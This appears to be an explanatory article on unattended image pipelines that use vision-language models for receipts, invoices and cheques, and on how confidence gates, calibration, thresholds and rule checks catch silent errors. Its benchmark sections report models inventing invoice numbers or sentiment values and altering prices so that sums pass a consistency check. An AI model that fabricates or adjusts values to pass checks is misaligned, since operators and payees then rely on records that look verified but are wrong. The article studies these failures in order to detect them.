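# Unattended image pipelines: how well models flag their own errors, and how silent errors get through

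## What is an unattended image pipeline, and what is a silent error?

An unattended image pipeline is a system that takes in images in bulk, uses a model to decide something about each one, and acts on most of those decisions without a person looking at the image. Organisations use these pipelines to process expense receipts, invoices, application forms, scanned records, camera footage and photos that customers upload. The model is now often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The operator sends a photo with an instruction such as "give the merchant, the date and the total", and the model returns those values. *Lessons from a Decade of Document AI Work* (2026), a practitioner's account, dates this design to about 2023. Earlier pipelines used a chain of separate programs to find a field on the page, read its characters and interpret them.

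People still check images in an unattended pipeline, but only the ones the system flags. Banks call this straight-through processing. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports from the Singapore bank OCBC that manual checking still makes up the bulk of the cost per document at most financial institutions, which is why skipping it is appealing. Whether skipping it is safe depends on how well the flags match the model's mistakes.

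### One receipt, from upload to payment

Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt for $48.20 and uploads it to the company's expense system. The first steps are ordinary software engineering. *Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes them for a system that reads scanned forms. An intake service stores the image, creates a tracking record in a database and puts the document's number in a queue. A worker process takes the number from the queue, fetches the image, calls the models and stores the result. If a worker crashes, the queue passes the document to another one.

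The next step is the model call. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a tutorial built around expense receipts, splits this step into two calls. The first reads the photo and returns the merchant, place, time, line items, subtotal, tax, total and any handwritten notes. The second receives only those values, without the photo, so it uses any misread value as if it were correct. It decides whether the expense needs an audit by checking for purchases unrelated to travel, totals above $50, sums that do not add up and a handwritten "X".

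The model's answer then goes to the gate, which either accepts it automatically or sends the image on for further processing. The gate usually compares a confidence score with a threshold, and it may also apply fixed rules such as a check for duplicates. The operator sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a missed error against the effort of a review. Images that aren't accepted normally go to a review queue, where a clerk sees the photo beside the extracted values and corrects them. They can also go to a larger model. For example, the system of Fehlis and colleagues sorts pages by type with a small classifier and passes the 4% with low confidence to a vision-language model.

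If the gate accepts the receipt, the expense system pays the employee $48.20 and posts the amount to the accounts. Nobody has a reason to open the photo again unless an auditor picks it or someone complains.

### Visible failures and silent errors

Software can detect many of the failures on this route by itself. The call to the model may time out, or the model may refuse to answer. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's guide to answers in a fixed format, describes a separate field for refusals, and status codes for answers cut short by a length limit or a content filter. The output may also be malformed. In *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, 31 of the failures (30%) came from a stray comma before a closing bracket, which strict parsers reject. In all these cases the pipeline has no usable answer, so it can retry or send the receipt to a clerk, which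 adds delay and labour.

A silent error is a wrong decision that passes downstream with no flag, failure message or review. Suppose the model reads $48.20 as $43.20. The output has the right format, the total is plausible for a restaurant, and the confidence score is high, so nothing flags the error. The employee loses five dollars and the accounts are wrong.

A fixed output format does not prevent this. OpenAI warns in its guide that an answer in the required format can still contain mistakes, and that a model may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the requested fields. For example, a model asked to extract receipt data could return an invented receipt for a photo of a cat. Standard monitoring also misses such cases. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services built on language models, notes that a web request counts as successful even when the well-formed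 reply contains an invented answer.

As models improve, a larger share of their errors is silent. *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for document extraction, found that models below about four billion parameters fail mostly on output format, for instance by returning the list of requested fields instead of their values. Between two and four billion parameters, the failures shift to misread, invented and missed values. An operator who sees failure messages disappear after upgrading the model therefore learns little about its accuracy.

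In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial systems, including the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic bank cheques. Every output parsed correctly, but all four fields were right on only 15% to 45% of the cheques, depending on the system. The remaining 55% to 85% overstates the share of silent errors, because many of the errors were extra dates returned alongside the correct one, which a rule allowing only one date would catch.

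Rules like this would not have caught another of their results. They trained a small open model on about 3,000 cheques, all dated 2024, then gave it 400 Indian-style cheques with a different layout and date format. It returned "06/05/2024" for every one. Each answer is a valid date on its own, so only someone looking at the whole column would notice the error.

The Indian cheques were edge cases for that model, meaning they were unlike most of the inputs the pipeline was tested on, and errors are more likely on such inputs. Receipts also include many edge cases. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 receipts and tickets for a benchmark in *From Recognition to Reasoning*; ferry tickets made up 1.4% of them and documents in languages other than English 2%. Their error analysis also describes several kinds of plausible but wrong values. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often made up a likely-looking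 invoice number when a receipt had none. Models read "$" as US dollars on receipts from Canada or Australia, and swapped day and month in dates like 02/03/24.

Models sometimes changed the price of a line item, or added a tax line that was not on the receipt, so that the items summed to the total. This is the most awkward finding for a pipeline, because the altered record then passes a rule that checks the sum, an obvious safeguard for receipts. Wang and colleagues' own fine-tuned model left fields blank in 849 cases, which the gate can detect, and invented values in 248. Gemini invented 516 values.

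Errors in the extracted values do not always lead to wrong decisions. In the OpenAI tutorial, o4-mini, a small model from 2025, misread several prices on a Walmart receipt. Its four line items add up to $48.42, but its subtotal was $50.77. The second call checked that subtotal plus tax matched the total and reported no arithmetic error. The receipt still went to audit because it was over $50 and unrelated to travel. A $30 fuel receipt with the same kind of misreading would have passed without an audit. Before counting errors, an evaluator has to decide whether to include wrong line items or only wrong payments.

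### 100,000 receipts a day

In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 receipt photos a day. The model's answer counts as wrong if it would lead to a wrong payment. The model gets 3,000 photos wrong, so its accuracy is 97%. The gate sends 10,000 photos to clerks, including 1,800 of those the model got wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the gate | 88,800 | 1,200 | 90,000 |
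| Sent to clerks | 8,200 | 1,800 | 10,000 |
| Total | 97,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |

Four figures describe this gate:

- Coverage, the share of images the gate accepts without review, is 90,000 / 100,000 = 90%.
- The accepted error rate, the share of wrong answers among those the gate accepts, is 1,200 / 90,000 = 1.33%.
- The share of errors caught is 1,800 / 3,000 = 60%.
- Needless reviews, where a clerk opens a photo that the model had read correctly, number 8,200.

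Researchers, including Jin and colleagues, call the accepted error rate selective risk. *Lessons from a Decade of Document AI Work* instead uses automation precision, the share of accepted results that are correct, which here would be 98.67%.

A gate that picked 10,000 photos at random would catch about 300 errors and let 2,700 through. Its accepted error rate would be 3%, the same as the model's overall error rate. The gate in the example does much better, letting through only 1,200 errors. A perfect gate would send clerks all 3,000 photos the model got wrong and no others. At 1,200 silent errors a day, the pipeline would make 438,000 wrong payments a year. Fehlis and colleagues make a similar point at a smaller scale, noting that a page classifier with 98% accuracy still misroutes 20 documents a day when 1,000 arrive.

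Coverage and the accepted error rate mean little on their own, because a gate can reach 100% coverage by accepting everything or eliminate silent errors by accepting nothing. Wrong acceptances and unnecessary reviews also differ in severity. Jin and colleagues treat one wrongly approved amount or account number as a serious financial and compliance error, and a correct value sent to review as a small loss of efficiency.

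### Calibration and discrimination

The gate needs a score that separates likely errors from likely right answers. This can be the model's stated confidence, which the model outputs in words or as a number when prompted, or token confidence, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.

Calibration is how closely confidence values match the actual frequency of correct answers. In the wording of *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), answers with confidence *p* should be correct about *p* of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) sets out. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

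ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A model that reads 1,000 receipts might report 95% confidence on 600 of them and be right on 92% of those, then report 70% confidence on the other 400 and be right on 60%. Its expected calibration error would be 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points.

Calibration lets an operator estimate how many outputs are wrong without checking each image. If the accepted receipts have an average confidence of 98.67%, and the score is calibrated on those receipts, about 1.33% of them will be wrong. The score has to be calibrated on those particular receipts because it can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on edge cases. Suppose 1,000 receipts all have a confidence of 90%, and 900 are right. They include 940 ordinary receipts, of which 870 are right, and 60 ferry tickets, of which 30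 are right. The score is calibrated for the whole group even though half the ferry tickets are wrong.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold moves, the gate accepts a changing share of the right answers and a changing share of the wrong ones, and the curve plots one share against the other. (The receipt gate accepts 91.5% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, which is one point on its curve.) The area has a simpler reading as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula with ties counted as one half:

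AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

Here C⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 95%, 90% and 80%, and two wrong ones have 85% and 60%. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a pipeline uses only one, so two confidence scores with the same AUROC can let through different numbers of errors at 90% coverage.

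A model that reports "90%" for every receipt and is right on 90% of them has an expected calibration error of zero. But every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. The gate can't separate right answers from wrong ones, because a threshold at or below 90% accepts every receipt and a higher one rejects every receipt.

A model can also have poor calibration but perfect discrimination. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model whose scores sit just above one half for one class and just below it for the other. For receipts, that would mean a score of 51% for every right answer and 49% for every wrong one. These numbers are badly off as probabilities, but a threshold of 50% catches every error. Rescaling the scores can therefore repair calibration, but it doesn't change discrimination as long as the order stays the same. Real models fall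 between these extremes, and many rank their own errors poorly.

### The cheque readers

Banks judged cheque-reading machines by coverage and error rate long before vision-language models existed. In the 1990s they paid clerks to type in cheque amounts, and they considered an automatic reader worth buying once it could read half of the cheques with less than 1% error and reject the rest for human operators to read. Engineers wrote this target as 50% correct, 49% reject, 1% error. These are percentages of all cheques, so in the terms used above, the coverage is 51% and the accepted error rate is about 2%.

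One of the first readers to pass that mark used a neural network to recognise the characters. It then estimated the probability that its best reading of the amount was correct, and rejected the cheque if the estimate fell below a threshold. On 646 machine-printed business cheques it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly and rejected 31%, also with 1% wrong. Because the error rates match, the two readers can be compared by how many cheques clerks still have to read, though 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques. NCR, an American maker of banking equipment, built the reader into its machines. Banks in the United States began using it in June 1996, and within two years it was reading millions of cheques a day.

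The same figures are available for a system that now reads handwritten land registers in Bangladesh. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, tested its gate on index pages from villages that were not in the model's training data. The gate passed 52.8% of the pages, and 19 of the 2,702 it passed were wrong, an accepted error rate of 0.7%. It held back 97.2% of the wrong pages. At the land office, a member of staff still quickly compares each passed page with the scan, and a second person approves every record.

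## How should a pipeline decide which images a person must see?

A clerk should check a receipt when the expected loss from paying it automatically is larger than the cost of checking it. C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970, and most later work on models that can decline to answer builds on it.

### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, *C* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of a review. Assume for now that reviewers are always right, which real clerks are not. If the gate accepts the answer, the expected loss is *p* × *C*. If the gate sends the image to a clerk, the company pays *c* whether or not the answer was wrong. Review is therefore cheaper when

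*p* × *C* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *C*

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company $25 on average, including the work of correcting it, and a review costs $0.50. The threshold is 0.50 / 25 = 2%, so the gate should accept receipts with a confidence of at least 98%. A receipt with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of $1.25, so it should go to a clerk. At 1%, the expected loss is $0.25, so the company should pay without a review.

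*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the gate only has to determine whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. A receipt with a 0.1% chance of error gets the same treatment as one with 1.9%.

The rule fails when the model reports an error probability below the threshold but the true probability is above it. Suppose the model reports a 1% chance of error on each of 10,000 receipts but gets 4% of them wrong. The gate accepts them all, and the 400 errors cost $10,000, whereas reviewing every receipt would have cost $5,000. If the true probability is always four times the reported one, the operator can correct for this by lowering the threshold to a reported 0.5%. But if the model understates its error probability only on crumpled receipts, the lower threshold also sends clerks many flat receipts that were safe to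 pay.

In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) therefore advise against applying Chow's formula directly to estimated probabilities. They prefer to set the threshold using the measured shares of right and wrong answers that pass at each setting. The operator has people label a sample of images, tries each threshold on it and adds up the costs. This works even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, provided they separate right answers from wrong ones well.

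### The curve of accepted error rate against coverage

We can draw a curve from the same labelled sample by sorting the images by confidence, accepting them one by one from the top, and plotting the error rate among the accepted images against coverage after each one. Each threshold corresponds to a point on this curve. The table continues the invented example of 100,000 receipts a day, with the costs above.

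| Coverage | Silent errors | Accepted error rate | Daily cost of errors and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 3.00% | $75,000 |
| 90% | 1,200 | 1.33% | $35,000 |
| 80% | 600 | 0.75% | $25,000 |
| 70% | 450 | 0.64% | $26,250 |
| 60% | 350 | 0.58% | $28,750 |

This curve is flat at 3% for the random gate described earlier. For the perfect gate, it stays at zero up to 97% coverage and then rises to 3%.

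Moving from 90% to 80% coverage sends clerks another 10,000 photos, which contain 600 errors (6%). Reviewing them costs $5,000 and prevents $15,000 of losses. The next 10,000 photos contain only 150 errors (1.5%), so reviewing them costs more than it saves. The gate with 80% coverage is the cheapest of the five.

At 90% coverage the gate is too lenient, even though the accepted error rate of 1.33% is below the 2% threshold. That rate is an average over all accepted images, and the many easy receipts lower it, but Chow's threshold applies to the least certain images the gate accepts.

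Operators who can't estimate what a wrong decision costs can instead set the highest error rate they will tolerate and accept as many images as possible, or set the number of images their clerks can handle and minimize the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best gate has the same form in all these cases. It accepts images whose probability of error is below a threshold, sends those above it to a person, and may have to choose at random among images exactly at the threshold. The error rate measured on a sample can be lower than the true rate by chance, so a threshold meant to guarantee an error rate needs a statistical margin.

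### Two tests of thresholds

Ortiz (2026) measured such a curve for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*. The model received up to 18 still frames from a video and a question with five possible answers. It returned a choice, or null if the frames did not settle the question, along with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. The 300 questions covered, in equal numbers, what a scene shows, the order of events, and the causes of events.

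With no threshold, the gate accepted 98.7% of the answers, and 23.6% of those were wrong. A threshold of 0.71 reduced the share accepted to 63.7% and the error rate among accepted answers to 9.4%. At 0.92, only 52 answers remained, and one of them was wrong. The threshold gave only coarse control because the model mostly output a few round values such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Raising it from 0.71 to 0.83 changed almost nothing, but raising it further to 0.92 removed nearly three quarters of the remaining answers.

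Ortiz repeated the test with six frames per video. Without a threshold, the error rate rose to 27.4%. With a threshold of 0.71, the gate accepted 53.7% of the answers, and 9.3% of those were wrong, so it withheld more answers than before while its error rate held steady. Ortiz still concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence, because losing two thirds of the frames lowered its average stated confidence by only 3.3%. That conclusion seems too harsh for stated confidence, since the error rate without a threshold rose by less than four percentage points. The results for token confidence, which came from a separate prompt, are more worrying. When the model saw frames from only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but its average token confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

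A confidence threshold that works for one model can also fail completely on another of similar accuracy. *Cheap When Confident* compared Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with Pixtral-12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on 40 multiple-choice questions about geometry diagrams. The aim was to accept confident answers and pass the rest to a person, a search step or a stronger model. Both models got between 67% and 69% right, but average confidence on wrong answers was 0.70 for Haiku and 0.94 for Pixtral.

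For Haiku, the accuracy of accepted answers rose from 72% to 80% at 60% coverage and 86% at 40% coverage. Pixtral's accuracy on accepted answers never exceeded 75%. Pixtral gave 63% of its answers the same top confidence, so no threshold could bring coverage below 63% without rejecting everything. Choosing at random among the tied answers would lower coverage but would not, on average, improve accuracy. Four rounds of feedback in the prompt did not measurably improve accuracy or calibration.

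At 40% coverage, the 40 questions yield only 16 answers, so the exact size of Haiku's gains is uncertain. The large number of tied answers is harder to explain by chance. An operator who replaces one model with another of equal accuracy needs to measure the curve again, because the old threshold may no longer hold back any answers.

### Thresholds for each field and type of image

A receipt contains several values, and some errors cost more than others. If a wrong merchant name costs $1 to correct, then under Chow's rule a clerk checks the name only when the chance of error is above 50%. The threshold for the total stays at 2%.

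Accuracy differs between fields too. In the receipt benchmark of Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 0.91 on values it had to convert to a standard format, such as dates, but 0.58 on lists of line items. F1 counts both missed and wrong values, and a perfect score is 1. When a payment depends on several fields, their risks add up. If errors are independent, five fields with a 1% chance of error each give the receipt a 4.9% chance of at least one error, well over the threshold.

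Each type of image needs its own threshold for a different reason. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a single threshold works only if a given confidence means the same chance of error for every type. This was not true of the ferry tickets in the earlier calibration example. A separate threshold above 90% for ferry tickets sends them all to clerks without changing which other receipts they see. Alternatively, the operator can rescale the confidence for each type and keep a single threshold.

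Both methods need labelled examples of every type, and rare types have few. Ferry tickets make up 1.4% of Wang and colleagues' collection, so a random sample of 1,000 receipts with that mix would contain about 14. If the model misreads 10% of ferry tickets, nearly one such sample in four will contain no misread ferry tickets. The operator can label extra ferry tickets, or send them all to clerks until there are enough labelled examples. At 1,400 ferry tickets a day, reviewing them all costs $700 a day.

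### Checks before the model

Before the model call, ordinary software can reject files that don't open, recognise photos already submitted, and measure sharpness, contrast and text height. This filter works with any model, saves the price of calls for the images it rejects, and makes each rejection easy to explain. It also catches a blurred photo early, while the employee still has the receipt and can take another.

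*Lessons from a Decade of Document AI Work* lists common faults in receipt photos, including odd angles, blur, shadows, covered parts, and long receipts photographed in several pieces. A filter can detect most of these faults, but it cannot predict which sharp photos the model will misread, and it will pass a clear photo of the wrong receipt.

Measurements of the whole image also miss local damage, such as a fold across the total. Jin and colleagues therefore measure sharpness, contrast and text height in the small area around each extracted value. They can only do this after the model call, once a separate text-recognition program has found the value on the page.

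### An output format with room for "unreadable"

The model needs a way to report that a value is missing or unreadable, and many formats don't provide one. *From Pixels to Structure* (2026), which trains small models to read documents, uses a target format that records missing or illegible text as an empty string and missing or illegible yes/no fields as "false". In an expense system using this format, a field for a handwritten "X" would be "false" both when there is no mark and when a shadow covers the corner of the receipt where the mark would be.

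The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for structured answers from images, tells models to enter a default value when they can't extract a required field. For text, this can be a row of "#" signs, which software can easily detect. For a field with a fixed list of options, it can be the first option. If the list for payment method is "cash, card", an unreadable receipt is then recorded as a cash payment, and nothing in the output distinguishes it from a real one.

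Formats that require a value also make models invent one. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen language models social media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. When GPT-5.5 could answer in prose, it made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. When it had to fill a required sentiment field, it made one up in all 40. With required fields, ten of the thirteen models invented an answer every time. Adding the option "insufficient evidence" reduced GPT-5.5's invented answers to zero.

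The extra option helped only some models. All nine open models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman also gave six models a written instruction not to infer sentiment, but when the fields were required, it made no difference for four of them. Some models refused instead of inventing answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied in prose in all 40 trials, which a pipeline would register as a visible failure.

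Usman's second test shows that the riskiest fields are those with no room for a note. On support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, because it could write "no quote available" in the text field. A receipt total is more like the sentiment field, since it accepts only a number. A second field can solve this by marking each value as read, unreadable or not present.

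These experiments used text, and guessing a crowd's mood differs from reading a price. But Gemini 3 Pro made up invoice numbers for Wang and colleagues' receipts, which suggests that the problem carries over to images. It did so even though their benchmark counts an empty field as correct when the receipt has no number, so permission to leave a blank is not enough. They trained their own model with rewards for correct blanks and penalties for invented values, which reduced false positives by up to 68.9% in complex fields. An operator who can't retrain the model can at least test it on receipts with known gaps before relying on the "unreadable" option. Even a model that uses this option properly won't flag a digit it has confidently misread.

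### Rule checks on the answer

An arithmetic check can catch some misread digits. If a receipt shows a subtotal of $44.00, tax of $4.20 and a total of $48.20, and a model reads the total as $43.20, the amounts no longer add up. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for document extraction, reports a case where a model read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. The same check would catch that error if the model read the other two amounts correctly. It would not catch another type of error in the benchmark, where a model takes an address from the wrong line of the page, because no rule connects an address to anything else.

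The details of a rule determine which errors it misses. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a checker that allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. That lets through errors of up to 24 cents on a $48.20 receipt and up to $25 on a $5,000 invoice. The checker also skips any equation with an empty field, so if a model leaves the tax blank and misreads the total, its output passes unless a separate rule requires a tax value.

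Check digits are stricter. An IBAN, the international bank account number, contains two digits chosen so that the whole number, after a fixed rearrangement, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. Misreading one digit always changes the remainder, and an invented account number passes about once in 97 tries. Most values on a receipt have no check digits. Jin and colleagues found that rule checks added little on their invoices and order forms, because the wrong values were well formed and none of the numbers had check digits.

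Language models sometimes alter a price to make a sum work, so the share of documents that pass a sum check is a poor measure of accuracy. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that 93% of invoices passed its consistency checks with an extractor based on a language model, compared with 80% for a method based on layout analysis and text recognition. The language model may have read the invoices better, or it may have changed some numbers so that they added up. Asking the model to fix a failed sum is risky for the same reason.

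A pipeline can catch these altered prices by searching the document's text for each extracted value. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes such a check, which preferably looks for the value beside a label such as "Total:". A price that the model changed, or an invoice number that it made up, usually appears nowhere on the page. However, the search depends on a text-recognition program, which also makes mistakes. On real invoices, Jin and colleagues could locate only about 86% of the extracted values, so sending every unmatched value to a clerk would create a large queue. Unless the search also checks the label, it accepts a number that is on the page but belongs to a different field.

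### The gate and the stronger model

The simplest way to combine the signals for each receipt is to flag the receipt if any check fails or if the confidence is below the threshold. Jin and colleagues instead trained a small model to give each field one probability based on 34 signals, including image quality, the value's position on the page and agreement with a second vision-language model. On real invoices, this gate could accept 28% of fields at a target error rate of 5%, and 49% at 10%. A gate using stated confidence alone could accept less than 2% at either target. Both targets are much looser than the 2% threshold for receipts. The invoices were also hard, with only about half of the extracted fields correct before any gate.

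A pipeline can send a flagged image to a stronger model before sending it to a person. The form-reading system of Fehlis and colleagues does this for 4% of pages. Its small classifier alone sorted pages with 92% accuracy, while the large vision-language model reached 98% at one cent per page. Using the large model only when the classifier's confidence was below 0.7 gave 96% accuracy at a tenth of a cent per page. Rechecking 4% of pages can raise accuracy by four points only if the classifier was wrong on nearly all of them. Flagging is rarely that precise, so rounding or differences between test samples may explain part of the gain.

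About 4% of pages still ended up in the wrong category, and most of those must be pages that the classifier passed with high confidence. Escalation can't correct these, because the pipeline never sends them to the stronger model. In the receipt example at 90% coverage, even a flawless stronger model would correct only the 1,800 errors among the flagged photos and leave the 1,200 silent ones. Pixtral's confident mistakes on the geometry questions would also remain.

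The stronger model also needs its own rule for when to send a receipt to a clerk. Suppose each call costs two cents and the model settles 6,000 of the 10,000 flagged receipts, leaving 4,000 for clerks. The company spends $200 on calls and saves $3,000 in reviews, for a net saving of $2,800. It loses that saving if more than 112 of the 6,000 answers, or 1.9%, are wrong. Flagged receipts are harder than average, so the operator has to measure the stronger model's error rate on them rather than on receipts in general.

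### The human queue and what happens when it is full

A clerk reviews the remaining images. Showing the clerk why the gate flagged each one helps, and the gate of Jin and colleagues can output reasons such as an unfamiliar layout or a disagreement between two models. If clerks cannot review everything, they should start with the receipts that have the largest expected loss, *p* × *C*, so a doubtful $900 hotel bill can come before a very doubtful bus ticket.

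Queues can also cause errors that no confidence score reflects. In Fehlis and colleagues' system, the queue originally sent a document to a second worker process if the first had not finished within 30 seconds. Some documents took longer, so the system produced duplicate results. Raising the limit to 300 seconds ended the duplication. In an expense system, the same error could mean paying a receipt twice.

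At one minute per receipt, 10,000 reviews a day take about 21 clerks working eight hours each. Suppose an update to the company's phone app makes photos blurrier, and the gate starts flagging 25,000 a day. The queue then grows by 15,000 a day until someone fixes the app. Lowering the confidence threshold until the clerks can keep up would accept more doubtful receipts on the days when the photos are worst.

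The operator should choose a default before this happens. For receipts, the safe default is to hold the payment and tell the employee that it will be late. A pipeline that checks camera footage for fire should instead raise the alarm without waiting for a reviewer. Chow's rule can also include the cost of holding. If a day's delay costs the company $1 in complaints and follow-up, holding a receipt and reviewing it the next day costs $1.50. Paying it at once is cheaper when *p* × $25 is less than $1.50, so on a day with a full queue the company should pay receipts with less than a 6% chance of error and hold the rest.

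## Can a model's confidence score tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

An operator can get a confidence score from a vision-language model in five ways: use its stated confidence, use its token confidence, ask it whether its answer is correct, ask it the same question several times, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods differ in cost and in how much access to the model they need. On the same images, one method can be good at scoring wrong answers lower than right ones while another does no better than chance.

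### Five confidence signals

An operator can get a stated confidence by asking for one in the prompt. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for an answer letter and a probability from 0 to 100. Small models may ignore such a request. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tried three prompts on SmolVLM, a small open model from Hugging Face, and got a readable number in one of fifteen attempts. The pipeline then needs a rule for missing numbers. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recorded them as 50%, but a gate can instead send those images to a clerk.

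Token confidence comes from the way the model writes. It produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Ferdous averaged the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually produced:

token confidence = (1/T) × Σ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, and x is the image and prompt together. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) used the geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp((1/T) × Σ log p), which falls further when one token is improbable. For multiple-choice questions, Dang and colleagues took the probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to 1.

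How token probabilities are combined into a confidence score matters for short values. Suppose a model misreads a total of $48.20 as "43.20" and writes it as three tokens, "43", "." and "20", with probabilities of 0.60, 0.999 and 0.999. The ordinary mean is 0.87 and the geometric mean 0.84, because the two near-certain tokens offset the 0.60 for the misread dollars. Using the probability of the first token alone, or of the least probable one, would give 0.60.

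The third signal, P(True), also uses token probabilities. After the model answers, a second prompt shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability the model assigns to "true". Because software reads the score from the token probabilities, it can take any value from 0 to 1, whereas stated confidence tends to be one of a few round numbers.

To measure agreement, the operator runs the same question several times with some randomness in the output and counts how often the answers match. Five runs allow only a handful of different scores, so many images get the same one. The software also has to recognise "$48.20" and "48.20 USD" as the same answer. Agreement can't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

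The last signal requires labelled examples. As a model processes an image, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations. A researcher records these for answers already marked right or wrong, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a document system that does this with activations recorded while the model critiques its own extraction. It also describes a probe whose training penalises confidence that stays high when the image is blank, since such confidence can't come from the image. A trained score may work poorly on kinds of images it wasn't trained on. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026), a study of what limit on error a gate can guarantee on medical images, found that estimators trained on natural images transferred poorly.

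| Signal | Extra model calls | Available for a closed model through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | Yes |
| Token confidence | None | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| P(True) | One | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| Agreement | Several | Yes |
| Probe on activations | None, but needs labelled answers | No, it needs access to the model itself |

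Providers differ in whether they make token probabilities available. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, obtained them from OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with the five most likely tokens at each position. Dang and colleagues describe them as readily accessible through standard APIs, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues write that commercial providers often restrict them. An operator should check that the exact model provides token probabilities before building a gate on them, because switching models could remove them.

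### Confidence on business documents

*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (August 2026) introduced ConfBench, a benchmark for testing these signals on document extraction. Most document benchmarks use clean pages, on which models make too few errors to test calibration at low accuracy, so ConfBench adds damage to its documents. The source documents are 75 real invoices for broadcast advertising, taken from the records of the US communications regulator (Islam, Rostami and colleagues, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented*, 2026). The fields include the advertiser, the gross total, the agency's commission, the net amount due and every line item.

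Software then added scanner dirt, stains and folds, ink showing through from the back, uneven lighting, compression, poor photocopying and other faults. The paper reports 20 such degradation pipelines, but the data release lists 18. The result is 1,346 document variants and more than 70,000 evaluations of single fields. The test measured stated and token confidence across four proprietary and three open models.

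Calibration ranged from near-perfect to severely overconfident, depending on the model. Within Anthropic's Claude family, confidence quality rose steadily with capability. Across families, parameter count was a poor predictor of confidence quality. Models also gave more accurate confidence when they received text from a character-recognition program along with the image. For token confidence, the first token's probability consistently worked better than the mean over all tokens or the margin between the top candidates. A likely reason is the dilution in the $43.20 example, though first-token confidence would not reflect doubt about the cents.

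ConfBench matches a receipt pipeline more closely than tests built on everyday photos do. But its 70,000 evaluations come from only 75 documents, all advertising invoices, so a model that is well calibrated on them could still be overconfident on ferry tickets.

In Kumar's test, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, extracted fields from real invoices and got 27% of the fields wrong. On 267 test fields, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, token confidence 0.71 and agreement across five runs 0.74. This means that when a right value was paired with a wrong one, the wrong value had the higher score more than a quarter of the time. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted every field if it used stated or token confidence. Agreement was by far the best calibrated of the three, but it cost five times as much to run and ranked the fields only slightly better.

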